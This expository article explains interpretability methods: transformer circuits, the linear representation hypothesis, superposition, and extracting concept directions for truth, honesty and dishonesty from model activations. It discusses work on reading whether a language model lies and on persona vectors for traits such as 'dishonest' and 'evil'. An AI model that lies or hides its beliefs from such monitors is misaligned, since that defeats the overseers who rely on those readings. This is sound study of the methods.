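# Finding High-Level Concepts in Neural Network Activations and Tracing Them to Circuits

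## Activations, weights, concept directions and circuits

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Some of this research looks for concepts that a person would recognise, such as honesty, deception or helpfulness. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are not labelled with concepts. Researchers try to find out whether a pattern in these numbers corresponds to a concept, whether changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour, and which parts of the network produce the pattern.

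Most of the methods come from two approaches. Representation engineering (RepE) is the study and control of models through patterns of activation at the level of whole concepts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divides it into reading a concept from the activations and controlling the model by changing them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation, component by component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its goal as a complete specification of that computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Both approaches now deal mostly with large language models, nearly all of which are transformers.

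### How a transformer computes

A transformer language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The embedding first turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then transforms these vectors. Each layer consists of an attention block, made up of several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The unembedding then turns the final vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

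Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe all this in terms of a residual stream. There is one running vector at each token position. A head or an MLP takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. No component overwrites what is there. The vector at the end is therefore a plain sum:

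final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one component adds stays there unless a later component adds the negative of it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that. The sum is convenient for analysis, because any linear score computed from the final vector splits into one contribution per component. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each block, a complication that the 2021 paper mostly folds into the weights.)

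An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. To compute its output at position $i$, the head

1. multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, giving $v_j = W_V x_j$;
2. takes a weighted average of the results, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$;
3. multiplies that average by another matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

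The weights $A_{ij}$ in the average make up the attention pattern, which the head computes using two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query, $W_Q x_i$, with the key, $W_K x_j$. Softmax then turns these products into the weights, which are positive and add up to one.

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The product $W_Q^T W_K$, called the QK part of the head, determines which positions the head draws on. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV part, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Either part can change without the other. For example, two heads with the same QK part might both draw on the most recent name, but one might copy the name itself while the other copies only its grammatical number. Each head works in a small subspace, often of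 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other's output.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (ReLU, for instance, sets negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. MLPs have been harder to understand than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models, partly because they had made much less progress on understanding them, and called this a major weakness.

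All the matrices above are weights. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every input. The vectors $x_j$ and $v_j$ and the attention pattern are activations, which change with the text. A finding about activations therefore depends on which texts the researcher chose to run. Researchers can study weights without running any text, but this shows only which operations the model can perform, not which of them matter on ordinary input.

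### Concept directions

A concept direction is a vector in activation space whose dot product with an activation serves as a score for a concept. Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher has found the direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ for positive sentiment, and that a sentence praising a film produces the activation $a = (3, 1, 2)$ at its last token. The score is

$$v \cdot a = 0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4.$$

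A sentence about the film's starting time produces $b = (-1, 4, 0.5)$, and its score is $-0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = -0.2$. The second activation is longer than the first, but most of its length lies along the middle axis, where $v$'s component is zero.

A readout is any method that turns an activation into a score or description of a concept. A probe is a readout trained as a classifier on labelled activations. Probes are usually linear, so training one produces a vector like $v$ and a threshold.

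Researchers also use such vectors to steer a model, adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour towards the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the vector that reads a concept and the vector that steers it are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of the same length. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that use it, the network's output stays the same, but the activation $a$ becomes $(6, 1, 2)$. A reading vector now has to be $(0.3, 0, 0.8)$ to give the old score of 3.4, while a steering vector has to be $(1.2, 0, 0.8)$ to have the same effect as before, because its first coordinate must double along with the activations. Evidence that a direction reads a concept well is therefore not yet evidence that the same numbers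 will steer it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats it as the theoretical foundation of RepE. Its best-known statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account, each feature, meaning a variable the model represents, has its own direction $W_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \cdots$. Only this step from feature strengths to activation is linear, so a feature may still depend on the text in a very complicated way.

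They also give a reason to expect features to be stored as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction. Recovering a feature stored in some other shape would take several layers.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2025, 447 of them from that year. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because any successful case satisfies it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the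 test data.

Researchers trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes that predicted whether each square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, but only the second corresponded to a direction in the model's activations.

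Theory also partly explains the link between reading and steering. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable inner product (the rule for measuring angles and lengths) can unify the direction that measures a concept with the direction that changes it. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding. Much work on concept directions uses middle layers.

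### Features that are not single directions

The clearest exceptions are cyclic. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle needs two dimensions, because a line would put the first and last days at opposite ends instead of next to each other. But any two unrelated directions also span a plane, so the paper defines a test for whether a feature is really two-dimensional. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test as a pair, because each can be treated as a separate feature.

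Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then edited the activation at the day's token, replacing its position on the circle with that of another day and setting everything else to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so finding such a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can use it.

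The points between two days on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and took this as a sign of continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The paper concludes that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. It tested only weekdays, which are discrete to begin with, and a concept like colour may behave differently.

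The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and, in a recurrent network, concentric shells for the position of a token. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) states that there is no accepted theory of how meaning is organised in these spaces. The strong version of the hypothesis looks false, at least if "direction" means a single line. The weekday circle lies in a flat plane, and Engels and colleagues are willing to call it linear in that sense. Many cases support the weak version, but they do not by themselves show that it holds for a new concept or a new model.

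### Superposition

In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so a large space can hold many more features if a little overlap is allowed.

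In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and their co-authors produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

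Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, the dot product with each neighbour's direction is about 0.31 rather than zero, and with each of the two far corners it is about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. This works when few features are active together, but the errors add up when many are, so superposition is useful only for sparse features. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

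If they do carry over, single neurons are poor places to look for concepts. Many neurons respond to unrelated things (a standard example is cats and cars), and superposition would explain why. Superposition also affects every concept direction, since a score computed as a dot product will include small contributions from other active features.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that is responsible for a specific behaviour. The components may be attention heads, neurons, whole layers or learned features. A circuit describes how the network gets from one state to another, whereas a concept direction describes a state.

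The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Two of the classes are central to their explanation. Name-mover heads act at the last position, where their QK part puts weight on the names earlier in the sentence and their OV part copies the chosen name into the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) change the name movers' queries so that little weight falls on John, the name that occurs twice, and the name movers copy Mary instead.

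Wang and colleagues found the heads by intervening on them, then judged the circuit by three measures: faithfulness (how much of the behaviour it reproduces alone), completeness (whether it leaves out heads the model uses) and minimality (whether it includes heads it could do without). The scores supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps. GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on such prompts, giving the right name on 79.7% of them in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

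### Where the two lines of work came from

Circuit research began with vision networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced how line detectors in one such network, InceptionV1, combine into curve detectors. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues extended this work to language in 2021, studying attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They found induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text and appear only in models with at least two layers. The work on GPT-2 small followed a year later and was, as far as the researchers knew, the largest attempt until then to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

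Work on concept directions goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors obey a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This arithmetic was less reliable than its fame suggests. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Researchers then moved from word vectors to the inner layers of networks, first with linear probes and, mainly in vision models, with directions for chosen concepts. By 2023 Turner and colleagues were steering language models with the difference between two activations, and Zou and colleagues had combined reading concepts from activations with steering under the name "representation engineering", using directions extracted from contrasting prompts.

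## Extracting a concept direction from contrasting prompts

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher runs a model on two sets of texts that differ in honesty, records the activations, and computes a direction that separates the activations for one set from those for the other. The computation takes a few lines of code, but choosing the texts is harder because the two sets usually differ in other ways, and the direction may represent one of those differences instead.

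### Truthful, honest and deceptive

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting anything false, from an honest model, which asserts what it believes, meaning what its internal state represents as true. A model that repeats a common misconception it has learned is honest but not truthful. If the same model lies about the subject, it may give the correct answer by accident. A wrong answer can therefore come from ignorance or dishonesty, and a benchmark that checks only whether answers are correct can't distinguish the two.

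Zou and colleagues do not define deception separately, and they use "deceptive" in much the same sense as "dishonest". Ordinarily, deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief, and a speaker can do that with true sentences. If a buyer asks whether a used car has been in a crash, and the seller answers "The last owner was a very careful driver", the answer may be both true and deceptive.

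Extracting a direction for truth requires both true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and kept to facts that the models very likely knew. This prevents gaps in the models' knowledge from affecting the results. But it also means the models' beliefs match the truth on almost every statement, so this data can't be used to tell whether a direction represents truth or belief.

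To isolate honesty, the prompts should keep the statement the same while changing the model's readiness to assert its beliefs. Zou and colleagues used only true statements and presented each one twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a dishonest one. The statement's truth therefore can't explain a difference between the two versions. But the researchers supplied the statements, so the model doesn't lie in the dishonest version, and the resulting direction may reflect the assigned role more than dishonesty itself.

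Data on deception would have to include scenarios with a listener and a reason to mislead them. Zou and colleagues used such scenarios for testing but not for extraction. In one, a student has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook to get rid of a D-, and the teacher asks what the grade was.

A dataset's name does not reliably indicate which property it varies. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for "truthfulness" in which one prompt asks for an accurate summary of an event and the other asks the model to make up plausible details. A model that follows the second prompt is inventing details on request, which is neither a factual mistake nor obviously a lie.

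### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their extraction procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. The procedure is to design a prompt that brings out the concept, record activations, and fit a linear model to them.

Prompt design depends on whether the target is a concept or a function. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* describes a concept as a static property, such as truthfulness, and a function as a dynamic one, such as power-seeking. Zou and colleagues treat truthfulness as a concept and honesty as a function, because honesty is something a model does while it writes.

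A concept template prompts the model to consider a concept. For truthfulness, the prompt begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question with an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". To complete this sentence, the model would need an estimate of how truthful the answer is. The researchers look for that estimate in the activation at the last token, without having the model write the completion. Zou and colleagues found that a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is, was much less accurate when they fed in the situations without the surrounding template.

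A function template comes in two versions, one that requires the function and one that does not. For honesty, one version says "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". The statement follows as if the model had written it. LAT cuts the statement off after each token in turn and records the activation at each cut. The reasoning is that a model has to carry out the function at every token it generates. Across the two versions, a ten-token statement gives ten pairs of activations.

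In symbols, let $T_f^+$ and $T_f^-$ be the two versions of the template, $q$ the instruction, and $a^k$ the response up to token $k$. The procedure collects

$$A_f^{\pm} = \{\text{Rep}(M, T_f^{\pm}(q, a^k))[-1]\},$$

where Rep returns model $M$'s activations at a chosen layer and $[-1]$ selects the last position. Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 stimuli were usually enough.

LAT then subtracts the activations within each pair, applies principal component analysis to the differences, and keeps the first component as the "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with a new activation is the honesty score. On held-out statements, the score identified whether the instruction had been to act honestly or dishonestly more than 90% of the time. This test used the same kind of prompt as the extraction, so it provides little evidence about whether the score detects lies told without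 an instruction to be dishonest.

### Which token and which layer

A transformer produces an activation at every token and every layer, so the researcher has to choose which activations to use. For concepts, LAT by default uses those at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer, but the researcher can instead use those at the word that names the concept. In the utility experiment, activations at the word "happiness" in the template gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and those at the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers.

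The choice of token matters more when the prompt contains a hint. Zou and colleagues added a remark in which the user guesses an answer and asks for the model's opinion. With LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. At the middle piece of the word "truthfulness", it fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. Perhaps the activations at the last token combine the model's judgement of the answer with preparation for a reply that will please the user. But with the 70B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell more at one piece of the concept word than at the last token.

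Marks and Tegmark used an experiment to choose where to read the model's activations. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a true statement about Toronto. Then they measured how far each replacement moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, including the full stop, where information about the whole sentence could plausibly be stored. They used the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

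Other researchers average activations over many tokens, which suits traits that a whole passage expresses. In their survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues list single tokens and averages as common options. They note that researchers often compute a vector at every layer and can then compare how well the vectors work.

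Middle layers tend to do best, but the choice of layer can change a result considerably. For LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, one set of LAT stimuli gave 54.2% on TruthfulQA at the layer chosen on validation examples and 64.2% at the best layer in hindsight. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) place the best layer for judging answers at 56–70% of the way through five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and describe this as a consistent transition in how models represent answers. However, their search started at a nominal depth of 60%, so it could not have found a better layer much earlier. The most accurate layer of the smallest Llama model also falls outside their range. They used validation questions to choose layer 9 of 16, which scored 44.7% on ARC-Challenge, but layer 12, three-quarters of the way through, scored 53.2% with the same method.

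### Four ways to fit a direction

Given $n$ pairs, let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the activations for the honest and dishonest versions of pair $i$, and let $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$.

**Difference in means** subtracts the average dishonest activation from the average honest one:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i.$$

The method requires a label for which set each activation belongs to, but the texts don't have to come in pairs. Anything that raises some differences and lowers others tends to average out, while anything that always changes with honesty stays in the vector.

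**Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors $z_i$ varies most around their mean $\bar z$:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (z_i - \bar z)\big)^2.$$

If all the $d_i$ point from dishonest to honest, their mean is the direction the researcher wants, and PCA subtracts the mean before looking for variation. For functions, LAT therefore reverses every second difference, using $z_i = (-1)^i d_i$. Half of the vectors then point toward honesty and half toward dishonesty, so PCA can detect the direction as variation. For concepts, LAT pairs stimuli at random, which has a similar effect because the more truthful answer is sometimes first in the pair and sometimes second.

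An example with four pairs and three dimensions shows how PCA can go wrong. Suppose the first axis stands for honesty and the third for something irrelevant, such as how formal the text seems, and that the honest-minus-dishonest differences are

$$(1,0,3),\quad (1,0,3),\quad (1,0,-3),\quad (1,0,-3).$$

The irrelevant values cancel in the average, so the difference in means is $(1,0,0)$, which is exactly the honesty axis. Reversing every second difference, starting with the first, gives PCA the vectors

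$$(-1,0,-3),\quad (1,0,3),\quad (-1,0,3),\quad (1,0,-3).$$

The four differences have mean zero. Their variance is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the third, and the two axes are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is $(0,0,1)$. This reading vector is unrelated to honesty, even though all four pairs showed the same honesty difference. LAT also normalises the differences, but these four have equal lengths, so normalising them would not change the component.

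PCA would have picked the honesty axis if the irrelevant values had been $\pm 0.5$ instead of $\pm 3$. Even with values of $\pm 3$, it would also have picked that axis if the two kinds of difference had strictly alternated, because every reversed vector would then have the same third coordinate, which PCA would remove when subtracting the mean.

Zou and colleagues describe the same failure in their own experiments, where a small fraction of LAT runs may score far below the average because a random sample of stimuli sometimes contains a superficial feature that the first component captures. They used far fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, which makes this more likely. When Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" were together whether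 they were true or false. Wehner and colleagues report a more general objection from Im and Li (2025), that the direction of greatest variance need not be the shift from negative to positive examples.

PCA is most useful when nobody has labelled the texts and the concept is the main thing that varies between them. For honesty, the activations are in effect already labelled, because the researcher wrote the instructions and knows which activations came from which. The researcher can therefore compute the difference in means without any further labelling. When Zou and colleagues compared methods on utility, the difference in means performed best overall across classification, steering and removal, although PCA also did well.

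**Logistic regression** fits a classifier to labelled activations. With $y_i = 1$ for honest and $y_i = 0$ for dishonest examples, it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot a_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ serves as the direction. It is a natural choice when there are plenty of labels and the only aim is to classify similar texts.

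Marks and Tegmark explain why $w$ can be a good classifier without pointing along the concept's direction. Suppose that truth moves activations along $(1,0)$ and an unrelated feature moves them along $(1,1)$. True statements lie at $(4,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$, and false ones at $(2,3)$ and $(-4,-3)$. The difference in means is $(2,0)$, exactly along the truth direction, but with a threshold of zero it classifies only two of the four statements correctly. On data that a line can separate, logistic regression converges to the separator with the widest margin. Here, that separator's weight vector points along $(1,-1)$ and classifies all four statements correctly. The vector's second coordinate cancels the unrelated feature and carries no information about truth.

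This is an example of the distinction Yao, Li and Liu draw between vectors for reading and vectors for steering. Zou and colleagues observed the difference when they studied the concept of utility. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but adding or removing its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour.

When the texts to be classified resemble the training texts, Marks and Tegmark replace $v$ with $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. In the example above, once a little noise makes $\Sigma$ invertible, the correction turns the vector towards $(1,-1)$. The uncorrected $v$ can still serve as an estimate of the concept direction.

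With small samples, the choice between the two supervised methods may hardly affect accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues computed a mean direction from 50 questions, each with one correct and several wrong answers, and trained logistic regression on the same activations. Across five models and two benchmarks, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

**Contrast-consistent search** (CCS) uses no labels, but it does need pairs of statements that can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and completed each one with "Yes", giving $x_i^+$, and with "No", giving $x_i^-$. They then looked for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. For each pair, the probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$ minimises

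$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. It would also be zero if both were 0.5, so the second term pushes one probability towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, whereas 0.5 for each gives 0.25.

The $\tilde\phi$ in the formula is the activation after subtracting the mean of its own group, which centres the "Yes" and "No" versions separately on zero. Otherwise, the probe could satisfy the loss by detecting which word ends the text. Even with this step, any feature that takes opposite values on the two versions, such as whether most people would agree with the statement, would fit equally well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this objection and notes that the next most prominent feature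 may not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test set and reported the better score.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted to be half "Yes" and half "No", averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. The strongest argument for CCS comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was designed for cases where people cannot supply reliable labels, and it is attractive there, but when labels exist it is less accurate than logistic regression and has no advantage to make up for it. Another method that needs no labels for the fit, LAT, soon outperformed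 it. Zou and colleagues reported an average of 82% for LAT and 69% for CCS on six datasets with the model DeBERTa.

### LAT on TruthfulQA in 2023

The best-known result for LAT comes from TruthfulQA, where Zou and colleagues compared three ways of getting multiple-choice answers from LLaMA-2-Chat models. The standard method picks the answer the model assigns the highest probability. The prompting method asks the model to rate how truthful each answer is on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high" and takes the probability-weighted average. LAT picks the answer with the highest score along a truthfulness direction.

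| Model | Standard | Prompting | LAT, three stimulus sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

The three sets of stimuli were 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge, five examples that the 13B model wrote, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. The similar results suggest that the direction didn't depend on one particular source. The procedure used labels only to choose the layer and the sign of the vector, with 25 validation examples for the first set and five or six for the others. This is very little supervision, but the choice of layer made a difference of up to ten points in the 13B model.

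Zou and colleagues concluded that the models represent truth internally. They also concluded, with less support, that most of the standard method's errors are dishonesty, with the model giving answers it "knows" to be false. Simply asking the 70B model for a rating raised its score from 29.9% to 59.2%, about three-quarters of the way to LAT's best score. The standard method measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, which can be high for a misconception because people often write it. A high probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model has asserted the misconception.

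These models are three years old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Armstrong and colleagues report 72–81% on TruthfulQA for five newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. But they extracted their directions from 50 labelled TruthfulQA examples, so the comparison doesn't show that their method is better than LAT.

### Persona vectors and generated contrasts

Writing contrasting prompts by hand limits how many concepts a researcher can study. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the work with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) have since used versions of it on lists of 240 traits. For a trait such as dishonesty, it works roughly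 as follows:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other telling it not to, along with a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers a pool of questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model scores each answer for how strongly it shows the trait, and the procedure drops cases in which the instructions didn't have the intended effect.
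4. The procedure averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and takes the difference in means between the two groups.

The questions and filtering rules vary between papers. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions and kept an answer only if the judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* used 240 questions, from ethics to everyday advice, so that no one subject would dominate the activations. It used unfiltered answers if fewer than five passed the filter on either side of the contrast. This happened only for the trait "evil", presumably because the model seldom gave convincingly evil answers.

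In LAT's honesty template, the model reads a fixed true statement under both instructions, so it never lies. This procedure fixes that by having the model write its own answers, which a judge checks for the trait. But the honest and dishonest answers differ in wording, so the average over their tokens includes differences in content and style. A judge that reads only the text also can't check what the model believed, so it may label an honest mistake as dishonest.

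One way to limit the effect of the wording is to measure the activations before the model starts its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) built a "dishonest" vector with Chen and colleagues' method and applied it to Qwen3-8B at two points: the last token of the prompt, before generation begins, and the average over the reply. The paper started with nine candidate traits and kept only "sycophantic", "evil" and "dishonest", because their vectors were approximately linearly independent.

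*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extended automatic contrasts to 1,036 pairs of concepts. For each pair, a language model received a one-sentence description and wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. Each story starts from the same setup as its match on the other side, which keeps most other factors equal. The collection cost about $500 to generate.

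Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a concept and its opposite, because pairing the same concept with different opposites can give different vectors. For example, the opposite of honesty could be lying or overclaiming, and one of their pairs contrasts "intellectual honesty about limits" with overclaiming. A vector from that pair should respond to boasting, but there is no reason to expect it to respond to a lie that isn't boastful.

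They also measured how many examples a direction needs. They scored directions by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. With only eight stories on each side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.81–0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories and exceeded 0.99 with two halves of the full collection. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so a direction found from a few examples can score well and still change when more are added. LAT runs often used stimulus sets at the small end of this range.

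Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, such as plain text or a reply to a request, and obtained nearly identical vectors. LAT depends strongly on its template, and the difference comes from which tokens each method reads. LAT reads one token at the end of a question about the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues average over the story's tokens after the first 50, and any surrounding text is the same on both sides of the contrast, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction.

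### What else differs between the two sets

A consistent difference between the two sets of texts will enter the direction whether or not it belongs to the concept. For example, when prompts present two options marked A and B, Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order, because the direction may otherwise encode the letter. For the same reason, they generally prefer matched pairs to unrelated texts.

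Other confounds, such as the probability of the text, are harder to spot. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction extracted from those statements alone could therefore represent likely text rather than truth. Inserting "not" reverses the relation, giving a correlation of −0.63. For example, the model still ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that completion makes the statement false. Training on both kinds of statements makes it harder for a direction to succeed by tracking probability.

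Armstrong and colleagues found that the choice of negative example can introduce a confound. To find a direction for correct answers, a researcher could take the activation for a question with its correct answer and subtract either the activation for the same question with an empty answer or the average activation for the question with wrong answers. Subtracting the empty-answer activation gives a direction that mostly captures the presence of an answer, which Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness", rather than its correctness.

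They tested both on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options and guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The baseline was again the model's most probable answer.

| Model | Baseline | Correct minus empty | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

For Llama and Gemma, the direction from empty answers did little better than guessing, even though it was more consistent than the direction from wrong answers. Armstrong and colleagues measured consistency by dividing the length of the average difference by the typical spread of the individual differences. This ratio was 27 to 49 for the contrast with empty answers and only 8 to 10 for the contrast with wrong ones. The vector from empty answers is very stable because adding any answer, even a wrong one, changes an activation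 in much the same way every time. The agreement between examples that Scherbakov and colleagues looked for is therefore necessary for a trustworthy direction but far from sufficient.

Armstrong and colleagues call the contrast with empty answers "standard", which overstates how common the mistake is in work on truth and honesty. Marks and Tegmark compared true statements with false ones, and Zou and colleagues compared answers with other answers or honest instructions with dishonest ones. One exception to the finding is layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, where the two contrasts gave almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and the direction from empty answers was slightly more accurate (58.0% against 53.2%). Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't separate answer-ness from correctness at that depth, but they haven't tested this explanation.

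## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

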